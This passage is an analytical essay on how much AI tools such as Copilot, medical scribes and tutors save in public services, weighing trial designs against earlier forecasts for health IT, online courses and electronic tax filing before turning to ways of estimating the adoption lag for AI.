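The 26-minute figure comes from a single survey question. Near the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them each day, with options from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". It scored each answer at the middle of its range, counted the top answer as 60 minutes and took the average. There was no comparison group, so respondents had to imagine how long their work would have taken without the tool. Users also had a reason to give high estimates, since 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

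The respondents were also keener than the average licence holder. Only 2% had never used Copilot, but usage records show that about a fifth of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. If those people saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents, the average saving falls to about 21 minutes.

To avoid guesswork about savings, DWP also surveyed staff without a Copilot licence. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information, and treated the difference as the effect of Copilot. The result depends on which non-users make a fair comparison, because licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who were much more interested in AI than other staff. The unadjusted difference was 10 minutes a day. It rose to 11 minutes after DWP allowed for grade, age, job and health,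 and to 19 after it also allowed for interest in AI.

DWP's explanation is that AI enthusiasts spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot, so enthusiasts with a licence should be compared with enthusiasts without one. That may be right, but DWP asked people how interested they had been only after they had used the tool, and those who ended up liking Copilot may remember having been keen from the start. The adjustment could then distort the result.

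A bigger problem with the 19 minutes is that it appears to be the average saving on one task, not the total for a day. DWP's separate estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching, and average 19. Their sum is 155 minutes, more than two and a half hours a day. That is hard to believe, since only 30% of DWP's own users said they saved more than an hour. The tasks probably overlap, so a person who summarises a document while writing an email counts the same minutes twice. DWP's data are fairly good evidence that users spent less time on routine work than non-users did, but poor evidence of how much less.

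DWP also asked its users directly how much time they saved. Their answers average about 37 minutes a day when scored the way the Government Digital Service scored its survey. The estimate for this one department could therefore be 10, 19 or 37 minutes, depending on the question and the adjustment.

The Department for Business and Trade gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff, so as not to hear only from enthusiasts. For a week, users kept a diary of each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without it. Unlike in the other two trials, the evaluators counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the user threw away what Copilot produced or did the task only because Copilot was available. This correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours per task. For generating images, it turned a saving of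 1.5 hours into a loss of 0.5 hours.

After this correction, the time savings staff reported in their diaries agree closely with the cross-government figure. Multiplying the saving on each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it, then dividing by the 300 diaries, gives about two hours a week, or 24 minutes a working day, compared with nearly an hour without the correction.

Its evaluators were more sceptical because they also asked whether the saved time had led to more or better work. Colleagues without Copilot had noticed no improvement in those who had it. But the evaluators spoke to only six such colleagues, and say productivity was not a key aim and they collected little data on it. Their finding therefore leaves open whether Copilot improved productivity.

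Eleven people did short timed tasks, six with Copilot and five without. An analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
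| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few to establish any of these numbers. Still, the diaries showed an average time saving on data analysis, while the people who were timed took longer with Copilot and made more mistakes. Slides took much less time with Copilot but were much worse, so measuring only time would show a large gain. Models have improved a great deal since late 2024, so the Excel and PowerPoint results in particular are probably out of date, but it is still difficult to measure time by asking people.

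### AI that writes doctors' notes

Hospitals have a better way to measure time, because electronic record systems log how long a doctor spends writing each note. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor then corrects. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot at one American medical group, where the logs showed that frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, a little over an hour in a working week. In a survey, most of the doctors reported saving hours a week on work outside clinic time. The survey covered everyone, but frequent users ought to have saved more than the rest, so the difference in coverage probably doesn't explain why the reported savings were larger.

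According to a 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the best evidence comes from two randomised trials. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to their usual way of working. After two months, doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the comparison group. Doctors with DAX spent 1.7% less, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The confidence intervals overlap a lot, so the trial doesn't show that one product is better.

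Doctors used the AI scribes in about 30% of their visits. If Nabla's whole effect came from those visits, it cut the time spent on notes for them by about a third. For a hospital buying the tool for every doctor, however, the average reduction across all visits matters more, and the trial's estimate of that ranges from almost nothing to 17%.

The other trial, at the University of Wisconsin, had 66 clinicians and ran for 24 weeks. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, gave everyone the scribe but chose at random who would start first, so that those still waiting served as the comparison. The clinicians used it for a median of 71% of notes and spent about 20 minutes less on notes in an eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers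 removed the most extreme 3% of readings.

In a much larger, non-randomised study, Rotenstein and colleagues compared more than 1,800 clinicians who took up AI scribes with 6,770 who didn't, at five American health systems over more than two years. Time on notes fell by 16 minutes, or 10%, for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes, according to TechTarget, but only 32% of users used it that often. These clinicians may have been the ones the tool suited best, in which case pushing the others to use it more would achieve less.

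### Extra patients and lower burnout

The five-system study is also the most useful on output. Clinicians with scribes saw about half a visit more each week, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.81 (ReachMD). They had only about 20 visits a week to begin with, according to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, so this is an increase of roughly 2.5%. If a visit takes half an hour, 20 visits take ten hours, and the scribe saves about 20 minutes of note-writing over that time. The extra half visit would take up 15 of those 20 minutes. On these assumptions, the clinics used most of the saved time for extra care, and the output gain is small because the time saved was small.

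Billing rose by more than visits did. In an observational study of 1,565 doctors by the University of California, San Francisco, those who adopted AI scribes recorded 5.8% more relative value units a week, the units Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Some of the gap between this and the 2.5% rise in visits may come from longer or more complex visits, and some from fuller billing for the same care, as happened with some electronic records. At Wisconsin, AI-drafted notes matched the final billing codes better than notes clinicians wrote themselves, scoring 6.87 out of 10 against 5.94.

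Wisconsin found a more direct saving after the trial. As it extended the software to 556 clinicians, the number who used remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. But the result depends on what the AI replaces. A hospital that swaps human scribes for software may save money while its doctors do more of the typing. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of such tools, describes a pilot in one emergency department where doctors spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with an AI scribe, against 1.8 minutes with a human one.

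Emergency departments report the largest gains in patient numbers. In an evaluation sponsored by NHS England at nine London sites, emergency staff saw 13.4% more patients per shift and appointments were 8.2% shorter, according to EMJ's *AI-Scribe Shows Major NHS Benefits*. RNZ's *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds* (2025) reports about one extra patient per shift in two New Zealand departments. A likely reason for the larger effect is that patients are already queuing, so a doctor who finishes early can call the next one. But these were pilots, in which the most willing staff often go first, and the number of patients seen also depends on how many turn up.

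Studies with weaker designs look most impressive on burnout. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. People who try a new tool in a bad month often feel better the next month regardless of the tool. The randomised trials still found an improvement. Wisconsin's clinicians scored 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale of exhaustion and disengagement, and in Lukac and colleagues' trial an overall score for burnout and working conditions improved by just under three points on a scale from 10 to 50. Professional fulfilment at Wisconsin did not rise significantly.

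Saving twenty minutes a day probably doesn't explain all of this. Clinicians interviewed at Wisconsin said they could concentrate on the patient instead of the screen. If less exhausted doctors stay in the job longer, the gain in output could eventually be worth more than the saved minutes, but trials of two to six months are too short to show it.

The quality of AI-written notes is also uncertain. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human clinicians, all working from recordings of the same standardised visits. The human notes were better on every measure, including accuracy and thoroughness. In practice a doctor corrects the AI draft, which improves the note but uses some of the time saved.

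### Simulated patients

AI scribes do much better in simulations than in clinics. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that scribes cut the time spent on notes by 69% in simulated consultations, about seven times the proportional saving in the five-system study. The simulation measured encounters in which the clinician used the tool, but real clinicians leave it off for many visits and do some record-keeping unrelated to the conversation. Even in the simulation, consultations were not significantly shorter overall.

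The same caution applies to diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) had an AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist doctors work through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very difficult published cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. This is strong evidence that AI can diagnose, but it doesn't show how many more patients a hospital would diagnose correctly. That also depends on whether doctors consult the system and accept its answer when they disagree. Patients would then need the right treatment to benefit. The simulation also left out waiting lists for scans. The study shows how large the benefit might become, but the scribe trials measured what health services have actually gained from a much simpler tool.

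### What AI tutors did for test scores

A standard deviation measures how spread out test scores are. On a test with the usual bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of pupils score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations is about 4 marks, and a loss of 0.37 is between 5 and 6. The gain would move a pupil in the middle of the group to the 60th percentile, and the loss would move that pupil to the 36th.

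Three randomised trials that reported in 2026 range across almost exactly that distance.

| Trial | How learners used the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, grades 7 and 8 | In pairs, during lessons that a teacher planned and led | +0.26 after eight weeks |
| Tennessee, 18 middle schools | On request, while practising in remedial classes | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| US university, 30 instructors | Access to a tutor built into the course | −0.37 on final grades |

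Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half the classrooms used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini chatbot in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. In those periods, the teacher introduced the topic and wrote the opening prompts, pupils worked in pairs at a tablet or computer, and the teacher then led a discussion. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training, and an outside company wrote and ran the tests.

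The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers record trials in advance, lists 1,423 pupils with both test results, so about a fifth of those who enrolled are missing from that comparison. Google was testing its own product. The trial compared ordinary teaching with a package that included devices, pair work and structured lessons as well as the AI, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

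Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is high partly because pupils in these countries usually learn little in a year, between 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations on Google's figures. Pupils who started ahead gained more. The effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation of prior achievement, so a pupil one standard deviation below the average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Mindspark in Delhi, by contrast, had helped weak pupils about as much as strong ones.

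The Tennessee trial is larger and much longer, covering 18 schools over two school years. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose grades within those schools to practise mathematics on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The other grades had their usual remedial classes, which often included other software without a chatbot.

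Nearly every pupil (96%) tried the tutor, but the median pupil sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tool is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students don't use it that way". In a different programme, pupils averaged two to five minutes a week when the schools expected an hour, according to LA School Report.

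The gains in Tennessee were about what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy without any AI. Its founder, Sal Khan, prefers another estimate from the study, 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). That is a fair estimate of what steady practice achieves, but neither figure isolates the effect of the tutor. A school district planning a budget should expect the smaller one, 0.06, because pupils leave the programme or miss sessions. The software cost only about $15 per pupil a year and ran in classes that schools were already staffing. Even the smaller gain is a good return on that, so this may be a real productivity gain that owes little to generative AI.

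The most worrying result comes from the American university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same course and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students may have let the AI do the thinking. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary school students with unrestricted use of GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse in an exam without it. Students whose version gave only guidance did not do worse. This explanation may not apply to the university, and final grades do not measure the same thing as an independent test.

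How people used the tutors seems to explain more of the variation in results than the quality of the AI does. In Sierra Leone the teacher decided when pupils used the tutor and what for, and 69% of them reached the 12 hours requested. In Tennessee pupils decided whether to ask for help. But using a chatbot is not enough if students use it to avoid the work. Two more experiments that Oreopoulos and Low review fit this pattern. A chat-based mathematics tutor raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations in Ghanaian schools that set aside two sessions a week for it, and British pupils did at least as well with AI-drafted replies that a human tutor checked as with a human tutor alone.

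### Lesson planning

AI can also save teachers time without pupils using it. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in Lesson Preparation* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools. One group planned lessons with ChatGPT and a short guide, and the other used no generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent about 56 minutes a week on planning, 31% less than the other group's average of about 81. Experts who didn't know which lessons had involved AI found no difference in quality.

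Teachers in both groups recorded their own planning time, so nobody had to guess how long planning would have taken without the tool. The saving was 25 minutes a week, about as much as the Copilot trial reported per day. This figure covers only some of a teacher's lessons, so the total saving might be larger. The percentage can mislead, because a 31% cut in a task that takes under an hour and a half a week is only about five minutes a day.

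### The same comparison in private firms

The closest private counterpart to the British office trials tested the same software with a much better design. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues report a six-month trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the researchers measured time from the software's own records. Averaged over everyone who got a licence, whether they used it or not, time spent on email fell by a little over an hour a week. Regular users saved more. Time in meetings did not change significantly, perhaps because one person can speed up their own email but can't shorten a meeting alone. Most of the team worked for Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in finding larger savings.

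In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The company did not assign the tool at random, but it introduced it in stages, so agents still waiting for it provided a reasonable comparison.

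| Measure, with a comparison group | Public services | Private firms |
|---|---|---|
| Time, from computer records | 16 to 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day (US clinicians) | About 15 minutes less on email per day (Copilot users) |
| Work completed | About 2.5% more visits (US clinicians) | 15% more issues resolved per hour (support agents) |

AI tools appear to save public-service workers about as much time as office workers in private firms. The figures cover different tasks, and the confidence intervals in the clinical trials are too wide to rule out a moderate difference in either direction, but there is no sign that public-service workers get less help. Most of the apparent gap between studies comes from their methods. British officials reported larger savings from Copilot than Dillon and colleagues measured among private workers, but the officials were estimating their own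 savings, so this does not show that Copilot works better in government.

The gap in completed work is large, but the jobs are very different. A support agent spends nearly the whole shift on the conversations that the AI helps with, and the next customer is already waiting. If 16 minutes is 10% of a clinician's time on notes, notes take about 160 minutes per eight hours with patients, so even a tool that halved that time would free only 80 minutes. A caseworker with a backlog of claims would be a fairer public comparison for the support agent, but none of the three British office trials counted finished cases, and DWP left its Jobcentre staff out of its trial. When researchers measure time in the same way, the effect per user appears to be about the same in both sectors, but there is too little evidence to compare completed work.

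## How did earlier forecasts for public services fare?

Trial results can easily be scaled up to a national total by multiplying the time or money a tool saves each user by the number of people who could use it. RAND researchers did roughly this for electronic health records in 2005, and Congress was still debating the result three years later.

### RAND's $81 billion

*Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) began by estimating how much American healthcare would save if it gained as much from computers as other industries had. It attributed productivity gains of about 1.5% a year in retail and wholesale, and about 8% in telecommunications, to computers. It calculated that annual health spending would be lower by an average of $346 billion if healthcare gained 1.5% a year from 2002 to 2016, and by an average of $813 billion if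 it gained 4%, half the telecommunications rate.

The figures are this large because the gains compound. If productivity rises by a fraction g every year, the same care costs 1/(1 + g)^n as much after n years. Over 14 years, growth of 1.5% a year makes the final year's bill about 19% lower (1.015^14 is 1.23), and growth of 4% a year makes it about 42% lower (1.04^14 is 1.73).

In *Health Information Technology*, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues (2005) thought that healthcare mostly lacked the conditions behind the big gains in other industries, such as strong competition on quality and cost. They based their forecast on studies of what electronic records had saved in particular hospitals and clinics. They applied those savings to each new adopter and assumed that adoption would reach 90% in fifteen years. They forecast that the savings would by then be $77 billion a year, including $34.7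 billion from shorter hospital stays and $13.7 billion from nurses spending less time on administration. Avoiding harmful drug errors added about $4.5 billion, which brought the total to more than $81 billion. They put the cost of the systems at about $8 billion a year.

The forecast $77 billion was about 4% of the roughly $2 trillion the country spent on healthcare each year. Spread over fifteen years, that is a gain of less than 0.3% a year, under a fifth of the rate in the retail scenario. Hillestad and colleagues described the savings as "potential", meaning that they assumed hospitals and doctors would widely adopt connected systems and use them effectively.

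### What the Budget Office objected to

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws, argued in 2008 that it could not use the figure because of this assumption. Congress needed to know the likely saving, and split incentives gave many doctors little reason to use the records to cut costs.

The Budget Office also thought the evidence was one-sided, because Hillestad and colleagues had left out findings of no saving or of a loss, attributing them to poor implementation. Some of the favourable evidence was thin too. The estimate for shorter hospital stays, the largest item, came from three studies. Two covered a single hospital each and reported reductions of 5% and 30%, and the third used data from 1996, when hospitals were already cutting costs under pressure from insurers. The forecast also counted savings from no longer fetching paper charts. But about half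 of doctors worked in practices with fewer than four doctors, where the person who fetched the charts typically also booked appointments and sent out bills, so the practice couldn't cut the post.

The remaining objection was that RAND used the 2004 level of adoption as its baseline, as if no more hospitals would have bought the systems without a new law. If adoption would have risen from 20% to 60% anyway and a law raised it to 90%, the law would be responsible for 30 of the 70 points of growth, and for about $33 billion of the $77 billion.

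In its reply, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs*, RAND called its estimate conservative because it left out possible savings from billing, medical research and better management of chronic illness, and counted a benefit only if more than one source supported it. RAND said it had omitted only a few negative results, mostly errors caused by the software, because it assumed systems with such faults wouldn't spread. It also invited the Budget Office to put different assumptions into its models.

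Peter Orszag, director of the Congressional Budget Office, answered in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that nothing in the reply changed his view. He objected that the study answered a different question from the one Congress was asking, and that people had used it in the policy debate as if it answered both. He had not accused RAND of carelessness. The two sides were closer than their letters suggest. A month later, in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Hillestad (2008) told senators that broad adoption was "necessary but not sufficient" for the transformation he hoped for.

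The Center for Information Technology Leadership had also estimated savings of about $80 billion a year, which may have made RAND's number look safer than it was. But the Budget Office pointed out that RAND looked mainly at savings inside hospitals and practices, while the Center counted only savings from exchanging data between them. The similar totals were a coincidence, so neither study confirmed the other.

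### Adoption came and the savings didn't

RAND researchers Kellermann and Jones (2013), in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, checked whether the country had met the conditions behind the 2005 forecast. By then annual health spending had risen from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Systems from different suppliers still couldn't exchange records, and only about 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had even a basic system. Doctors found the software hard to use, and insurers still mostly paid a fee for each service. Kellermann and Jones concluded that the 2005 analysis was sound and that the savings would follow once the country met its conditions.

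This defence is hard to refute, because if a forecast assumes effective use, any disappointing result can be blamed on ineffective use. But part of it has since been tested. By 2019, about fifteen years after RAND's starting point, about four in five hospitals had a basic system, with the help of the federal payments. That was not far below RAND's schedule, but the savings did not arrive with the systems. The National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence* found that no study had shown a favourable effect across the industry.

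Slow adoption therefore explains little of the shortfall. RAND's error was to take savings from places that had used the software well and apply them to everyone. Kaiser Permanente and Veterans Affairs, which came closest to meeting RAND's conditions, did gain from their electronic records, so Kellermann and Jones may be right about what would happen if every hospital worked that way. But a forecast needs to include the chance that they won't. Clifford Goodman of the Lewin Group, a consultancy, judged this correctly from the start, writing that none of the savings were likely to show up in total national health spending, according to Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005).

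### Half of all high school courses

The best-known forecast for schools failed at an earlier step. In 2008 the business scholar Clayton Christensen and Michael Horn predicted in Education Next's *How Do We Transform Our Schools* that about half of American high school courses would be online by 2019. Enrolments in online courses had grown from 45,000 in 2000 to about a million in 2007, or 1% of all courses.

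The forecast came from plotting the ratio of the online share of courses to the traditional share on a logarithmic scale, which turns an S-shaped diffusion curve into a straight line, and then extending that line. It put the online share at 10% after about six years and 50% by 2019.

The calculation uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share. Log-odds rise from −4.60 at a 1% share to −2.20 at 10%, an increase of 2.40 in six years, or 0.40 a year, which is the r in the diffusion formula. A 50% share has log-odds of zero, so at that rate the remaining 2.20 takes another five and a half years, and the curve reaches 50% between 2018 and 2019.

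The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that online courses could eventually replace every other course. Early data can't show whether that is true. The table compares their curve with one that has the same growth rate and 1% share in 2007 but levels off at 10%.

| Year | Online share if the ceiling is 100% | Online share if the ceiling is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| 2004 | 0.30% | 0.32% |
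| 2007 | 1% | 1% |
| 2013 | 10% | 6% |
| 2015 | 20% | 7% |
| 2019 | 55% | 9% |

The curves are almost identical up to 2007, too close for any survey of the time to distinguish. Christensen and Horn wrote that one can typically read the slope of the line before the new approach has 2% or 3% of the market. That may be true, but the slope doesn't show how large a share the approach will eventually reach.

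Nobody kept a consistent count afterwards. The best estimate, from Education Week's *Online Classes for K-12 Schools* (2017), is that pupils took about 4.5 million supplementary online courses in 2014–15. The forecasters counted a million courses as 1%, so that is about 4.5%, compared with the 20% on their curve for that year. The count leaves out pupils who studied entirely online, so the true share was somewhat higher. Even the curve with a 10% ceiling overestimated the share, which suggests that growth had also slowed.

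Schools offered online courses much more widely than students took them. *Online courses*, a survey by the National Center for Education Statistics, found that 50.4% of public secondary schools offered at least one fully online course before the pandemic. In nearly half of those schools, no more than 10% of students took one.

### Why the courses didn't spread

Within months, Zucker (2008), in *Lost in Cyberspace*, identified the forecast's weak point: Christensen and his co-authors used "computer-based learning" and "courses delivered online" interchangeably. Nearly all online high school courses had a human teacher. If that continued, the forecast required half of all high school teachers to teach only online, without saving much money. Florida's state-run online school, the largest in the country, received 11% more per course for teaching and administration than an ordinary school did.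 Cheap courses taught by software might have spread the way the forecast described, but almost none existed.

Christensen and Horn theorized that a cheaper product takes over a market by first serving people who have nothing better, such as pupils at a rural school with no advanced mathematics teacher, and then improving until everyone wants it. Online courses did well with that first group, but they rarely replaced courses that schools were already teaching, since the schools already had teachers and rooms for them. Watson (2019), in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right*, adds that in public schools the people who buy courses are not the people who use them, and that school districts also answer to voters. A pupil who would prefer the online version can't switch to it the way a shopper can switch to a cheaper radio.

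Horn, who co-wrote the forecast, has partly defended it. His *Data Support Disruption Theory As Online, Blended Learning Grow* (Education Next, 2013) restated it to mean courses that were online "in some form or fashion", mostly mixed with classroom teaching. When the deadline arrived, his *Hype, Hope and Humblepie for Predictions About Digital Learning* (2019) cited a survey in which 58% of teachers used educational technology daily or on most days. He admitted that this hardly confirmed the prediction and that schools had mostly layered the technology over ordinary lessons. In *Has online learning really disrupted K–12 education in the US* (2020), written for an institute named after Christensen, Arnett thought the prediction was on target if judged by the use of digital tools. He also reported that 60% of educators rarely or never used adaptive software to let pupils work at their own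 pace.

This defence counts the use of digital tools rather than courses. A teacher who shows a video every morning counts as a daily user, but the course still needs the same teacher for the same number of hours. If the forecast means only that half of teachers would regularly use something digital, it came true without affecting what a course costs or how much pupils learn, both of which would have changed if the original version had come true.

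### A tax target that arrived late

In 1998 Congress passed a law restructuring the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, and set a goal for taxpayers to file at least 80% of returns electronically by 2007. They filed about 20% of individual returns electronically in 1998 and about 58% in 2007. The log-odds of electronic filing rose by about 0.19 a year, compared with the 0.31 a year needed to reach 80%.

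The share of individual tax returns filed electronically passed 80% in about 2012, roughly five years late and close to the date the slower projection implied. A new law helped at the end by requiring most paid tax preparers to file electronically from 2011. Business returns, which the goal also covered, moved online more slowly.

Congress correctly forecast how widely electronic filing would be adopted, but expected it to happen sooner. Unlike the savings from electronic records, the gains from electronic filing went to the people who had to make the change. Taxpayers usually got refunds sooner, and the IRS needed fewer clerks to type in figures from paper returns. The IRS could cut costs this way without redesigning the tax system, and it closed several processing centres as paper returns declined. Online courses, by contrast, saved money only if they replaced teachers.

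### Forecasts of AI have erred the other way

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

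| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
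| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

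Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The survey's clearest miss was on a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was again too low, by 20 points.

Todd traces some of his own errors to misreading the kind of curve that Christensen and Horn drew. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, but he had expected something more like 10% to 12%. Extending a straight line on that scale would have improved his forecasts of test scores, though Christensen and Horn went wrong when they did this for schools. Test scores suit the method better because their ceiling is known, and because a model can improve on a test without anyone rearranging a timetable or giving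 up a fee.

In Todd's results, forecasters underestimated what AI can do by more than they underestimated how much people use and pay for it. Most were right that the wider economy would barely have changed yet. Todd thinks only one of his own numbers may prove too high, a median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026. It depends on customers finding enough use for AI to keep paying for it.

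## How can the lag for AI be estimated?

A forecaster can apply the lags of earlier technologies to AI, or can work out the gain from AI in each sector step by step and compare when the gains arrive. Using earlier technologies is quicker, but the answer depends heavily on which ones the forecaster picks.

### Shifting the private curve

Forecasters can estimate the lag from a reference class, a set of comparable past cases. They draw the diffusion curve for private firms and shift it later or earlier by the lags in those cases.

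AI use among British firms with at least ten employees rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Fitting the diffusion formula to this rise gives a growth rate r of about 0.5 a year if the ceiling is 80% or more. Most public bodies are large, so a better starting level is the share of large firms using AI, which was 49% in June 2026. If that share levels off at 90% and r stays at 0.5, three-quarters of large firms will use AI by spring 2029.

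| Past case | Adoption lag | Public bodies reach 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computers, where governments led | −1 year (assumed) | spring 2028 |
| Office computers in 2003, roughly level for similar jobs | 0 | spring 2029 |
| Federal agencies "perhaps lagging" large firms around 1990 | +1 year (assumed) | spring 2030 |
| Hospital records without federal payments | +6 years | spring 2035 |

The dates span seven years, and the rows differ only in the case used. Some of the lags are also uncertain. Bretschneider and Wittmer found that governments had more desktop computers per employee than private firms but didn't measure the lead in years. The six-year lag is roughly how much sooner American hospitals adopted electronic records because of the payments, so it stands in for the lag of a technology that public services need but nobody subsidises.

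Several well-known cases don't belong in the table. Veterans Affairs was early with electronic records only compared with other hospitals, and electronic tax filing was late only against Congress's target, so neither case measures a lag behind firms. Hill expects government to be slow to adopt AI because he thinks it was slow to adopt personal computers, cloud services and rented software. The survey evidence contradicts him on personal computers, and nobody has made a careful comparison for the other two.

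A forecaster can combine the cases by weighting them by how much they resemble AI. Weights of 25%, 40%, 20% and 15%, from the top row to the bottom, give a median lag of zero and a mean of about ten months. Only the hospital case raises the mean above the median. A forecaster who thinks AI in hospitals will need the same kind of subsidy should give that case more weight when estimating the lag for hospitals than for tax offices.

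These guesses can be checked against the short record of AI adoption. A growth rate of 0.5 a year implies that about 35% of large British firms used AI in March 2025, when 36% of British public workers said their organisation had adopted it. That suggests no adoption lag in Britain, though the first figure is based on data from firms and the second on an online panel of workers. In the United States, 25% of private employees and 21% of public ones used AI at least a few times a week in late 2025. With the same growth rate and an adoption ceiling of 80%, that gap implies a lag of about six months. Adjusting for the mix of jobs could raise the lag to a little over a year.

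These figures all measure take-up. The time from take-up to productivity gains varies even more across past cases. Federal agencies gained from computers about as fast as large firms did, while police departments that didn't reorganise went sixteen years without a measurable gain.

### Multiplying the steps

The alternative is to estimate each step between having a tool and getting something from it:

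gain = share of staff using the tool × share of working time saved × share of saved time converted

Staff in the British government's Copilot trial estimated that they saved 26 minutes a day, or 5.9% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If 60% of staff use the tool and managers turn 40% of the saved time into more or better work, the productivity gain is 0.60 × 0.059 × 0.40, or 1.4%. If managers convert 70% of the saved time, the gain is 2.5%.

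The 60% and 40% are assumptions, and the first is easy to get wrong because the share of staff and the minutes saved have to describe the same kind of user. People who save 26 minutes a day mostly use the tool every day, and only between 8% and 17% of American workers in government, healthcare and education did that in August 2026. With 13% of staff using the tool and 40% conversion, the gain is 0.3%, which is far too small to see in national statistics.

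Even the 1.4% gain applies only to labour, so in an office that spends 70% of its budget on staff, it is worth about 1% of the budget before subtracting the cost of the tool.

### Which step matters most

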